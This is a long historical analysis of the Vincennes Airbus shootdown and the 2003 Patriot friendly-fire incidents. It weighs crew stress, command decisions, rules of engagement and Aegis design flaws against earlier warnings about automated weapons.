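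The Post article also started an exchange titled "does AI kill?" in AIList Digest (1988), a mailing list on artificial intelligence. Ken Lee, who posted the article, asked whether anyone should use AI for life-and-death decisions. Several readers rejected the premise that Aegis used AI. Ted Jardine called it "patently ridiculous" to claim that Aegis had an AI component. Bill O'Farrell, of Syracuse University, suggested that the computer might simply have looked up radar and IFF characteristics in a table, and wondered whether the officials had their own motives for blaming AI.

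Some replies were more useful than the argument over the label. Jardine thought the main problem was that the system had drawn tentative conclusions from partial information. A properly built system, in Jardine's view, would have shown its users how tentative they were. John Ockerbloom, of Yale University, wrote that under pressure he would have no time to find out how a program had reached its decision, so an experienced person should rely on their own judgement. Bainbridge had described the same difficulty five years earlier, although Ockerbloom did not mention her. A reader at the University of Illinois held the captain responsible, but thought people might have exaggerated the system's reliability to the Navy. The reader also thought the Post article was a good argument against SDI or any other scheme that removed human judgement from the decision.

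The contributors who invoked an older warning drew on the case against SDI without quoting the essays and papers of 1985 to 1987. Their evidence for a fault in Aegis was a newspaper report based on anonymous officials.

### How the August findings changed the argument

The belief that Aegis had misled Captain Rogers lasted about a month. Shortly after the shootdown, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that Aegis had tracked the aircraft at 520 miles per hour and 7,500 feet, descending towards the ship. In early August officials leaked the findings of an investigation by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. According to Time's *Blaming men not machines*, the Aegis data showed the Airbus flying at about 400 miles per hour and 12,000 feet, and climbing. Sailors under the stress of their first battle had misread the data and passed false information to Rogers.

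The false altitude therefore came from people reading the display. But in *The Instructive Tragedy of the Airbus*, Chiu (1990) wrote in Peace Magazine that the Vincennes had miscalculated the altitude by 3,000 feet and shown the plane descending. The figure may come from the Navy's early statement that the aircraft was at about 9,000 feet, which the Los Angeles Times reported in *Focus on Aegis Electronic System* on 5 July 1988. Chiu's other complaint, that Aegis could not distinguish types of aircraft by their radar images, does not depend on the mistaken altitude.

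Critics in Washington told Time that nobody had ever tested Aegis adequately. They also suspected that officials had leaked the finding of human error to protect the system, on which the defence of the Navy's fourteen carrier groups depended. The suspicion was reasonable, because the evidence for what Aegis recorded came from the Navy's own investigation. The Sunday Times had reported that British electronic eavesdropping also found the airliner climbing, but that does not show what was on the ship's screens.

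The airliner's identification signals were in dispute, as was its altitude. The Pentagon had said the airliner sent both a civil signal and a military IFF signal like an F-14's. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) carried an ABC News report on 19 August that the airliner had sent only the civil signal and that the military signals "came from a distant plane". Time's sources thought the other aircraft was a C-130 transport at Bandar Abbas, although a C-130's signal differs from an F-14's.

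Steve Philipson gave a fuller explanation in the *RISKS-FORUM Digest* (1989) of 30 May, writing from memory after he had read the declassified report. IFF equipment picks up replies from a chosen area, and the crew had left theirs set to the airport for a long time. An F-14 on the ground had probably answered a signal meant for the Airbus, which was already in the air. That single reply was linked to the airliner's track and made the crew more inclined to think the airliner was a fighter.

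The later replies were all civil, and the screens showed them clearly, along with the current altitude. In Philipson's account, one junior officer nevertheless called out several times that the aircraft was descending and accelerating. A senior officer had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the claim without checking it. The captain believed that several sources agreed, but nearly everything he heard came from the same junior officer. At least one other officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, but this had no effect.

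Matt Jaffe had suggested that the Aegis screen kept an aircraft's last IFF code after the aircraft stopped sending it, so the old military code would have remained visible. Neumann had summarised Jaffe's comments on the system's design, and Philipson replied that this suggestion did not match the official report. Philipson concluded that the problem was a human one as well as a computer one, and that a less ambiguous display and clearer roles in the combat centre could make such errors less likely. By 1989 the argument had moved from whether Aegis had produced wrong data to whether people could use its correct data in a battle.

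This change may look like an attempt to save a theory from contrary evidence. A critic who first blames the computer for a false altitude and then for showing the true altitude badly could draw a lesson about computers from any accident. Chiu's article suggests that some critics did not notice that the evidence had changed.

But the revised argument predated the accident. Bainbridge had explained in 1983 why a person who monitors a computer may be unable to check it, and Borning had written about the danger of merging many sensor reports into one picture. Not all the critics had relied on the mistaken claim, made by officials and journalists, that the computer reached the wrong conclusion. Parnas had declined to judge, and Chapman and Lin had made arguments that did not depend on a malfunction. At about the time of the leaks, a contributor to RISKS Digest was already suggesting that the crew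 had failed to use all the information available to them.

The August findings weakened two of the warnings from the 1980s. If Aegis measured the altitude correctly, the misreading is not evidence of the hidden software faults predicted in the warning about testing, although the stray IFF reply might still count as a design fault. The warning about trust also loses much of its support, because the senior officer accepted a colleague's word over the figure on his own screen.

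The correction strengthens the automation warning, which requires that information that could have stopped the shot was within reach. The true altitude was in the system and on at least two consoles, but the captain did not receive it before he fired. It has not been proved, however, that the computer's speed or complexity kept it from him. The ship was turning hard under small-arms fire, the intercom was busy and people were shouting, and a crew with older equipment might have made the same mistake. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Crowe wrote of "a number of contributing factors".

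The critics did not compare the Vincennes with a simpler ship, though such a comparison would help. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* (1988), many admirals had objected to sending Aegis cruisers to the Gulf because they thought less complicated ships could do the job with less money at risk. This argument about cost does not show that a simpler ship would have recognised the Airbus. For the Vincennes, the later criticism reasonably refines the automation warning, but it is a diagnosis made after the event.

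### Hawley's prediction about Patriot

The critics have a better case with Patriot, because Hawley had warned about this weapon and this way of using it eleven years earlier. Before the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, some in the Army wanted to run it mainly in automatic mode. Studies that Hawley worked on suggested that this was unsuitable against aircraft because the software was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army at first instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

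According to Hawley, the Gulf War of 1991 changed this. Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too quickly for a person to control each step. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home pleased with the system and began to rely on automatic mode. In 1992 Hawley was working on a project about automated command and control and read the existing research on people and automation. He concluded that the Army was heading for trouble and urged the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious. When that failed, he explained his reasons in a paper, *The Human Side of Automation*. The project ended that year and he moved on to other work.

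In 2004 Hawley's director forwarded him an email in which Major General Michael Vane asked how crews could stay vigilant through almost 24 hours of boredom "followed by one minute of panic". Hawley understood that Vane was asking about the shootdowns, and said they had not surprised him. He later gave his old paper to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A few days after that, a warrant officer, one of the inquiry's leading technical specialists, told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

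This striking endorsement comes only from Hawley's own account, and the specialist is unnamed. The paper was unpublished until 2005, when the Army Research Laboratory issued a version by Hawley and two co-authors, so readers cannot tell from that version alone exactly what the 1992 text contained. Such a paper also could not have predicted "everything". Hawley says that specialists in his field are good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make, but very poor at predicting when or how often. Research on operators could not have predicted that the Tornado's IFF would fail or that a battery's communications equipment would still be in transit.

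The kinds of error match those in the warnings. Hawley warned that crews who believe a system is always right will stop making sensible checks, and he made much the same points as Bainbridge about monitoring a machine and taking over from it. The Army required "positive human control" over the weapon, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In Hawley's experience, officials considered the requirement met if someone was at the console, regardless of what that person was able to do.

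Hawley's success supports the computer professionals' case less than it seems to, and it gives little direct support to the warning about testing. Hawley was an Army psychologist and former air defence officer who drew on research into human performance and his own work with Patriot. He does not cite Bainbridge, though their arguments are similar, or Parnas, Smith, Borning or CPSR. If the shootdowns confirm anyone's prediction, they confirm one that came from psychology and the Army's own experience.

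Patriot does have one link to the weapons Parnas wrote about. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode had come from Safeguard, a missile-defence system that the United States briefly operated in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, with the computer controlling most of the battle. If the engineer was right, the Army had put the control logic of a nuclear defence into a weapon that worked in crowded airspace, which makes it easier to justify applying warnings about nuclear defence to Patriot.

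Parnas and Hawley would still draw different conclusions. Hawley thinks a high level of automation was entirely appropriate for Safeguard's task, and that the trouble began when the Army applied it in a different setting without enough thought. He also accepts that Patriot needs automation against large missile attacks, provided that crews are much better trained and learn when to doubt the system. Parnas thought that nobody could trust software for a nuclear defence. Someone can accept everything Hawley says about the shootdowns and still reject Parnas's argument about SDI.

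### The cases in the debate over autonomous weapons

More recent writers have used the Patriot shootdowns to argue about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In the preface to Hawley's 2017 account, Paul Scharre, who helped write Pentagon policy on such weapons, attributed the shootdowns to "a complex mix of human and machine failures" and thought they held vital lessons as weapons became more autonomous. He did not mention the Vincennes or any of the 1980s warnings in the preface.

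The journalist Kelsey Atherton made a similar argument in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. He too wrote about Patriot alone, drawing on Hawley, the official inquiries and recent work on military AI. For the F/A-18 shootdown, he relied on a 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, which found that Patriot had recommended firing and that the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". That finding supports the warning about trust, while Hawley's account of a tactical director who misunderstood what his own order would do fits the warning about automation.

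Atherton also reported that by about 2020 the Army had changed its manual so that crews could engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. Crews could use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, but typically used automatic. The manual-mode rule would not have covered either of the 2003 shootdowns, because it applied only to tracks labelled as aircraft and the computer had labelled both targets as missiles.

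In April 2026 the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) used the shootdowns to argue that Congress should require at least five seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. ARI lists Aegis among the weapons that have had autonomous functions for decades, but its main historical example is the F/A-18 shot down by a Patriot. In ARI's view, the director was nominally in control, but the machine made the decision in practice. ARI also argues, citing *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, that decades of automated air defence have made a reduced human role seem normal.

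ARI's case for human oversight rests on Hawley, Scharre, Bode and Watts, and psychological research from 2004 onwards, not on the computer professionals of the 1980s. Scharre introduced Hawley's paper, and both Atherton and ARI quote it, so these writers' accounts of what went wrong with Patriot are not independent. They also based their warnings on accidents that had already happened, so their agreement cannot show that an earlier prediction came true.

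ARI states that the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, and cites Hawley, but Hawley's paper contains no such figure. The Ministry of Defence reported that the Patriot crew had about one minute. A five-second minimum would therefore have made no difference in the Tornado case, because the crew had far longer than that and still believed the system when it classified the aircraft as a missile. ARI would also exempt defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay, which might well include Patriot when it fires at a target it has classified as a missile.

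ARI comes close to reversing the 1980s argument about software. It contrasts modern machine learning, whose decision rules emerge from training, with the older code in Aegis and Patriot, whose behaviour engineers can in principle specify fully and trace after an accident. ARI is therefore closer to McCarthy than to Parnas, who thought engineers could not in practice analyse even ordinary code this way. The F/A-18 shootdown gives Parnas some support, because Hawley and Central Command explained the false missile track differently.

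## The case that crews, commanders and orders were to blame

The Pentagon's own account of the Iran Air shootdown had little to do with computers. On 19 August 1988 Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and Admiral Crowe released Fogarty's findings and told reporters that the crew had made understandable mistakes in the "fog of war", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. They said that nobody had been negligent and that Iran bore a heavy responsibility. Others blamed Captain Rogers or the rules under which he fired.

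These explanations disagree with one another, though people often group them together as human error. A crew that misreads its screens under stress has made a different mistake from a captain who picks a needless fight. If the rules told Rogers to treat any unidentified aircraft as an attacker, much of the blame belongs to the people who wrote them. The explanations also have different implications for the 1980s warnings. Bainbridge and Borning expected people to fail when they had to supervise a fast machine under pressure, so a failure by the crew does not refute them. But a needless gunfight would have been dangerous with any equipment.

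### Crew error under stress

The ship's recordings showed the Airbus climbing all the way, but several crewmen remembered it descending. To explain the contradiction, Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist after his hearings closed. Drawing on their advice, he gave the opinion in the Joint Chiefs of Staff investigation that stress, "task fixation" and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. Task fixation means attending so closely to one job that others go unnoticed. Fogarty called the distortion scenario fulfilment, in which people fit incoming information to the events they expect.

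The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The tactical information coordinator, who kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, had no doubt after the stray IFF reply that it was an F-14. He used every gap on the internal circuit to remind his superiors of it during the gunfight, and by the end he was shouting. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, could not explain the reports of descent from the coordinator's screen, which would have shown the altitude rising. He thought fatigue and stress had most likely led the coordinator to see what fitted an attack.

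Crist also faulted how Rogers had organised his crew. Rogers had moved his most experienced air-defence officer to a seat beside him, where the officer also had to report to headquarters by radio. His replacement had qualified only through on-the-job training, and the coordinator, who thought the replacement weak, began to take the lead. The change removed a second check on the information that reached Rogers. Crist sent the air-defence officer a letter of censure for passing on the altitude without checking it, but Carlucci had the letter withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

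Fogarty also offered simpler explanations for the reported altitude. The coordinator might have called out only the range, which was falling as the Airbus approached, and his listeners might have mistaken it for altitude. Or he might have confused range and altitude on his display. Some of the memories may have formed after the launch. One supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away, but the recordings show that it reached that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell toward the sea. Testimony that the aircraft was descending is therefore weaker evidence of what people saw before the launch than the number of witnesses suggests.

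The medical evidence for the stress explanation was thinner than later accounts implied. The medical team spent three days with the crew, although the original plan had allowed up to thirty. Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, traced how the explanation came to be treated as more certain as one inquiry built on another. Rogers rejected it in *Storm Center* (1992) and quoted a draft of the medical team's report, which called it "highly implausible" that five or more people would share the same distortion. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, proposed a mix-up of track numbers instead.

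Rogers had an obvious interest in this argument, but the draft raises a fair objection. The objection is weaker if one person misperceived the altitude and the others heard him report it over an internal circuit, because five people would not then have had to make the same error independently. Crowe noted that three crewmen had supported the coordinator, and that it was unclear whether they had reached their view independently. Crist had applied scenario fulfilment mainly to the coordinator.

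On 6 October 1988 five psychologists testified to a House committee on behalf of the American Psychological Association. They concluded that "predictable failings" of human judgement under intense stress, compounded by complex technology, had clearly contributed to the shootdown. According to Roberts, they based this on Fogarty's report and the endorsements by his superiors, but Fogarty had said only that this might have happened. The psychologists knew a good deal about the effects of stress in general but had no new evidence about this crew. After their testimony, Congress funded a research programme on tactical decisions under stress, whose studies used the Vincennes as an example.

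It is also uncertain how much the false altitude mattered. About two minutes before the first report of a descent reached him, Rogers announced that he would fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. Crowe estimated that this report came only 20 to 30 seconds before the order to fire, and he doubted that it was decisive. Crist thought the last report might have been. The sequence of events supports Crist's view, because Rogers had let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark without firing. He had hesitated because the ship had detected no radar signals from it that matched an F-14. A report that the aircraft was diving at the ship could well have ended his hesitation.

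The stress explanation is compatible with the automation warning, since the psychologists themselves named complex technology as part of the cause. But it gives the warning little additional support, because so much of the stress came from the surface battle. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, the crew had trained with Aegis for a year, including in simulated combat, but had never faced the pressure of a real fight.

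Fogarty wanted the Navy to consider a psychological profile for people who work with systems like Aegis, and Carlucci announced psychological tests for operators. Both measures were meant to find people better suited to the job. But Bainbridge argued that some monitoring jobs are impossible for anybody, in which case selection would help only a little.

Scott Shuger, a former naval officer, blamed poor preparation more than stress. In *Why did the Navy shoot down 290 civilians?*, he wrote that a crewman had to search for the flight in hundreds of pages of small print in an airline guide. The flight was listed, but the crewman missed it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, a change of time zone and the flight's late departure. Fogarty, however, found that officers had regularly reviewed the airline schedules before that day.

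Shuger presented this as a human deficiency, not a mechanical one. But his example also counts against the designers because, as he pointed out, the schedules were not in the ship's computers. In Smith's terms, the machine's model of the sky left out scheduled airliners, and the crew had to add them by hand during a battle.

### An aggressive captain

The harshest criticism of Rogers came from David Carlson, who commanded the frigate Sides about 18 miles from the Vincennes. In September 1989 he wrote in *Proceedings*, the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, that officers in the Gulf called the Vincennes "Robo Cruiser". The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reported his guess that the crew wanted a chance to prove Aegis in the Gulf. In July 1992 John Barry and Roger Charles went further in *Newsweek*'s "Sea of Lies", which described an overeager captain,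 a panicked crew and an official cover-up.

David Evans made the fullest version of this case in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* (1993). The trouble began when Iranian boats fired at the Vincennes's helicopter. Its pilot had orders to stay at least four miles from the boats, but he admitted to Fogarty's investigators that he had flown to within two or three miles. He later denied it in a letter to *Newsweek*. After the boats fired, Rogers took his ship north at high speed for about half an hour, towards boats that seem to have been heading home.

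In Evans's chronology, Rogers asked at 9.39 for permission to fire, saying that the boats were closing on his ships. The Vincennes crossed into Iranian territorial waters at about 9.40 and received permission at 9.41. The boats did not turn towards the Vincennes until 9.42, and the ship opened fire at about 9.43. The Airbus began its take-off at 9.47, and Rogers shot it down seven minutes later. The public did not learn when the boats had turned until Crowe gave the time to a House committee in July 1992, four years after the accident.

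Evans argued that a slower approach would have given Rogers more time to sort out what was happening on the surface and in the air. If he was right, Rogers created much of his own time pressure. Fogarty and his superiors wrote at length about the few minutes before the launch but little about the half-hour before that. Evans also questioned why an Aegis cruiser was chasing small boats at all. The Navy had sent the ship to protect shipping from Silkworm missiles that Iran could fire from shore.

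Rogers told Evans that he went north to bring the helicopter back under the protection of his missiles. Evans replied that the helicopter could leave at three times the ship's speed, and that the ship's missiles already covered it. Rogers told *Navy Times* that he lost contact with the helicopter beyond 15 miles. He also denied ever entering Iranian waters. That denial is very hard to believe, because the International Civil Aviation Organization's report of December 1988, which used navigation data from American naval officers, placed the ship well inside them, and Crowe conceded the crossing in 1992.

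His motives are harder to establish. A former member of a naval training staff wrote to Carlson that Rogers had broken the rules of engagement in war games, but he wrote after the shootdown, when the outcome was known. On arriving in the Gulf in May, Rogers had told reporters that he faced "a low-level threat" and did not consider the Iranians an enemy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ship's Captain Discounted Threat on Arrival in Gulf*. He does not sound as if he was looking for a battle, although captains choose their words for the press.

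An incident on 2 June is better evidence because people objected to Rogers's conduct at the time, a month before the shootdown. An Iranian frigate was lawfully searching a merchant ship, and Rogers ordered the Sides to move behind it. Robert Hattan, whom Carlson was about to replace as captain of the Sides, protested that this would inflame the situation. Headquarters released the Sides from Rogers's control and told the Vincennes to back off. In *Storm Center*, Rogers presented himself as cautious and misdated the incident to 14 June, an error he later admitted.

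The Sides, which did not have Aegis, also provides a rough comparison. A data link gave Carlson virtually the same picture that Rogers saw on his large screens. Carlson concluded that the aircraft was not a threat because it was slow, climbing and emitting no radar signals, and because no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. Some of his men recognised its IFF code as civilian. But the Sides was not in a gunfight, the aircraft was not flying towards it, and none of its crew were reporting that the aircraft was diving. Carlson could think more freely in these conditions, so his better judgement does not prove that Rogers was reckless or that Aegis was to blame.

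Carlson did not warn Rogers. He told Evans that he began to doubt himself because the other ship was an Aegis cruiser with an intelligence team aboard, and "must know something I don't know". The reputation of the Aegis system and of the people around it helped keep an officer with a correct judgement from speaking up. Rogers's aggressiveness cannot explain Carlson's silence. The stress of battle also does not easily explain a failure inside the Sides, where two men remembered telling the tactical action officer that the aircraft was probably carrying pilgrims, but he did not remember hearing it.

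The argument about command competes with one part of the automation warning. Borning feared that weapons and policies would leave too little time for judgement. If the deadline came from a chase that Rogers could have avoided, his own decision, rather than a fast machine or a policy, left him short of time. A defender of the warning can reply that designers must expect some captains to be rash. That is sensible advice, but it applies to almost any weapon, and it does not explain why a crew with the correct altitude on its screens could not get it to the captain.

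### Rules of engagement and the blame on Iran

A cautious captain might also have fired if his orders left him little choice. After Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate Stark in May 1987, the United States revised its rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire. Captains did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first, and the rules stressed their duty to protect their ships. In 1991 the political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out how permissive such rules were. The Pentagon deleted most of the text of the rules from the released version of Fogarty's report, so outsiders cannot check the exact terms there.

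According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff investigation, an operator labelled the Airbus "unknown, assumed enemy" when it left the Iranian coast. Crowe argued that the later F-14 label made little difference, because the rules would have required the captain to treat an unidentified and possibly hostile aircraft in the same way. Carlucci saw a "sense of inexorability" in the recordings.

That first label was very hard for an airliner to escape. A civil IFF code did not clear it, since an attacker could send one. Nor did flying in an air corridor, because corridors covered at least half the Gulf and an attacker might hide in one. An F-14 could fly with its radar off, so the absence of signals proved little. Fogarty added that any aircraft might be on a suicide mission. The crew could have ruled out an attack if somebody had seen the aircraft, if it had answered the Navy's radio warnings or turned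 away, or if it had been flying very high, which Fogarty put at 25,000 feet. The Airbus was assigned only 14,000 feet for its short flight.

Blaming the orders is a stronger objection to the 1980s warnings than blaming the crew. If the rules required Rogers to fire at any unidentified aircraft that kept coming, even a clear and accurate display might not have saved the Airbus. The problem would be how little evidence the rules required before firing, and a ship with simpler computers would have been just as dangerous under the same orders.

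But the rules allowed Rogers to fire without requiring him to. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in his computer system. Carlson, under the same rules, judged the aircraft harmless. Other American ships had prepared to shoot at aircraft and recognised them as civilian just in time, according to The Christian Science Monitor, whose military sources called the Vincennes incident an accident waiting to happen. These near misses suggest that the rules made accidents likely, but that last-minute information could still prevent them.

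The warnings are thus more serious under permissive rules. Borning had written that officers would be slower to dismiss an alarm in tense times. The rules in the Gulf made that reluctance a duty, so a false label or a mistaken report could do more harm. Fogarty nevertheless recommended leaving the rules as they were.

The Pentagon also argued that Iran had caused the accident. Fogarty wrote that Iran "must share the responsibility" for letting an airliner fly near a battle. Crowe went further, arguing that Iran bore the principal responsibility because its boats had started the fight. The Los Angeles Times' *Operation a Success, but the Patient Died* had already printed an extract in July in which a commentator asked why Iran sent a civilian aircraft towards a warship.

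This presumes that someone in Iran knew about the battle in time to hold the flight. The ship opened fire only about four minutes before take-off. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* pointed out that Iran would have needed a central system that could pass news from its gunboats to its airline very quickly, and that nobody had produced evidence of one. Crowe himself accepted that the airliner had probably not been told. Evans's timeline also casts doubt on Crowe's claim that Iran started the surface battle.

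Crowe also called it negligent that the Airbus crew had not monitored the distress frequency or answered the radio warnings from the American ships. But Fogarty thought the pilot was probably busy with the climb and with two air traffic control centres, and he found the Navy's standard warnings ambiguous about which aircraft was being addressed. In the Navy's later report to the civil aviation organisation, only one transmission, from the Sides about 40 seconds before the launch, was clear enough that no other crew could have thought it was meant for them. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June a British Airways flight had turned as the USS Halyburton directed and nearly collided with another airliner.

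Even a strong case that Iran should have kept the airliner away from the ship would not explain the misidentification. That case and the 1980s warnings could both be right, because the warnings were about what the people on the ship could do once the airliner appeared.

### Blame in the Patriot cases

The Army was more willing than the Navy to hold an individual responsible. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. Hawley regarded the recommendation as hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a decision by what people learned only afterwards.

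His objection is persuasive because the director had only a few seconds before the missiles hit to notice that his order had caused a launch, doubt a track that three crews believed in, and intervene. A board that blames someone for failing at this is blaming them for failing at a job that Bainbridge thought impossible. Central Command's finding that the staff broke procedures before the launch does not depend on hindsight in the same way. If the staff did break procedures, the director may share responsibility for the shot.

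The Army also found fault with its own training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports on a 2003 friendly-fire briefing by the Army's centre for lessons learned. According to the briefing, Patriot's tactical control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track nearby aircraft had "atrophied". It urged crews to operate the system manually and to avoid leaving batteries on their own.

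Bainbridge blamed the loss of skill on machines that take over the work, but in the Army's account, skill was lost because instructors chose to practise against one kind of target and neglected another. An army could correct that choice without changing the computer. The two causes are hard to separate in Patriot's case, though, because success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 led the Army both to rely on automatic mode and to shift its attention to missiles.

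Weak training fits the Tornado shootdown well, since a crew that knew more about friendly air traffic might have questioned the system's labelling of the aircraft as a missile. It fits the F/A-18 shootdown less well, because the crew of Alpha Battery, who held their fire that night, presumably had similar training.

The last explanation is that the aircraft was at fault. Government Executive relayed reports that the Tornado had returned outside the zone set aside for friendly aircraft and that its identification beacon (IFF) could not communicate with Patriot. The RAF board later traced the communication failure to a fault in the IFF, which was a cause of the shootdown.

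An aircraft's failure to answer an electronic identification signal is a poor reason to conclude that the computer was not at fault. The Army's own briefing rated electronic identification as unreliable and described transponders that jammed when too many radars queried them at once. Such failures were therefore ordinary, yet Patriot's classification rules counted a missing reply as evidence that the target was a missile.

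## The case that design and procurement were to blame

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, but he also recommended changing parts of the design. Some engineers and researchers think the design was the main problem. In their view, Aegis and Patriot met their specifications, but the specifications took too little account of the people who would use the weapons in combat. On this view, part of the responsibility belongs to the contractors and to the officials who bought the systems, often many years before anyone fired them. Official inquiries seldom look that far back. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the Vincennes investigation report and none to RCA, the company that won the main Aegis contract in 1969.

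### The missing climb indicator

An Aegis console showed an aircraft's altitude as a number. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare readings taken at different times. Eric Lerner, in a 1989 magazine article that Ding quotes, described operators working out the difference in their heads, on scratch pads or on a calculator during combat.

Matt Jaffe, whose theory about old IFF codes Philipson disputed in 1989, worked on Aegis as a systems engineer at RCA in the mid-1970s. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system. He told Ding in 2023 that he had pressed for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so that crews would not have to work it out themselves, and had ended up "literally screaming at my boss".

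Jaffe accepted some of his managers' objections. The display had little room, and another figure would give the operator more to take in. The managers also pointed to the vertical width of the radar beam. A radar calculates height from the angle of its beam, and a wide beam leaves that angle uncertain. At 20 nautical miles, an error of a tenth of a degree would put the height off by about 200 feet. The Airbus was gaining only about 160 feet every five seconds, so an indicator that compared readings five seconds apart could have shown it falling. Comparing readings half a minute apart would have correctly shown it climbing, but the indicator would then have been slow to show a real dive.

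In the end, Jaffe's supervisor told him that the Navy had never asked for the indicator. Jaffe thought this was the real problem. RCA wrote a requirements document, sent it to the Navy, and then met with the Navy once, for a few hours. The Navy's views came from senior officers on the project who had not operated such systems.

The man who lost the argument gave this account almost fifty years later, though he was fair to the other side. It is less certain that the indicator would have saved the Airbus. According to General Crist, the coordinator who kept reporting a descent had a screen that showed the altitude rising. Someone who misread that number might have ignored an arrow too. The indicator would probably have helped the senior officer more, since he passed on the claim without checking it and could have seen the climb at a glance.

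### How track 4474 became another aircraft

Dotterway, an Air Force captain, traced the false report to a different part of the design. She based her account on interviews with Rogers, who reviewed her description of the events before she finished the thesis.

The ships in the Gulf shared their tracks over a radio data link. Each ship had its own block of track numbers, so that they could all use the same number for the same aircraft. When the Airbus took off, the Vincennes and the Sides detected it at almost the same time. The Vincennes numbered it 4474. The Sides numbered it 4130, which was outside its block, then briefly dropped off the link and reported the aircraft again as 4131. Aegis matched the two ships' tracks to one aircraft and kept the number 4131. This feature let a ship follow more contacts than it had numbers for. But nothing on the console alerted the crew to the change,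 and 4474 became free for another aircraft.

In the Gulf of Oman, the destroyer Spruance happened to give the track number 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft. Ding says the A-6 was landing on a carrier, while Rogers says it was on patrol, descending and speeding up as it reported to a radar aircraft. The British ship Manchester then joined the link that the Vincennes was using and brought the A-6's track with it.

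When the Airbus was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" Selecting the Airbus's symbol on the screen would have brought up its data, but according to Rogers, somebody typed the four digits instead. The computer correctly displayed the data for a different aircraft, which was flying fast and descending from 12,000 feet.

The ship's recordings support part of this. About two minutes before the missiles hit, a fire-control operator called up track 4474 for five seconds. It was 110 miles to the south-east, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, while the Airbus was approaching from the north-east. The number therefore belonged to another aircraft by then, and the operator looked it up at about the time Rogers remembered asking.

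However, the released record of that query gives only one altitude, which cannot show a descent. That detail comes from Rogers. The operator may have watched the A-6's altitude fall during the five seconds. Or somebody may have mistaken 11,900 feet for the Airbus's altitude and then read its true altitude, which was nearly 2,000 feet lower at the time. Both explanations are guesses, because the published investigation does not include the operator's own recollection.

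Dotterway also looked for evidence of the A-6 in the crew's recollections. She plotted witnesses' remembered altitudes against time and found only a weak downward trend, with a correlation of −0.49 (a perfectly straight fall would give −1). She then removed the points that roughly matched the Airbus's actual path and a few others that seemed out of place. The remaining points, from eight crewmen, had a correlation of −0.84, and adding the recorded query of 4474 brought it to −0.90.

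This evidence is weaker than it looks, because once the memories that fit a climbing aircraft are removed, the rest are likely to suggest a descending one. The crewmen had also heard one another on the internal circuit, which may have influenced what they remembered. Two of the remaining points are at 7,800 feet. Another sailor gave the same altitude in testimony, and Fogarty concluded that it came from the Airbus falling after it was hit.

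The speeds are more persuasive. Two crewmen remembered 445 and 450 knots. The Airbus never exceeded 385 knots in the recordings, while the A-6 was flying at 448.

Fogarty's suggestion that somebody mistook range for altitude explains other parts of the record. When the Airbus was 12 miles away, it was at 12,370 feet, so a call of "twelve" would have been right for either. As the range fell from 15 miles to 8, a listener who took the numbers for thousands of feet would have thought the aircraft was diving. This explanation does not require a second aircraft or a reused track number. It also accounts for a series of false calls, whereas the released timeline shows only one query of track number 4474. But it does not explain the speeds the crewmen remembered, unless scenario fulfilment led them to remember a speed that suited a fighter.

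Both mistakes could have happened. The A-6's data may have started the false report, and the range calls may then have seemed to confirm it. Rogers himself called the track numbers only one piece of the puzzle. The design was not the only cause of the mix-up, since the Sides had twice broken the rules for numbering tracks.

If Dotterway is right, the mix-up is some of the best evidence from the Vincennes for the automation warning. The computer had merged reports from two ships and changed an aircraft's number, and the crew could not allow for a change they did not know about. But Jaffe's indicator would have made the false report more convincing, because it would have correctly shown that the A-6 was descending. Ding uses both the missing indicator and the renumbering as evidence against the design, but the two problems would have needed different remedies.

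### What Pew and the Pentagon wanted changed

Richard Pew, a psychologist at the research company BBN, testified at the House hearing in October 1988. He argued that designers decide what to automate when they settle a system's basic architecture, so they need to start studying by then how operators will perform. Ding treats this as support for the design explanation. But Pew was describing weapons development in general and had not investigated how RCA designed Aegis.

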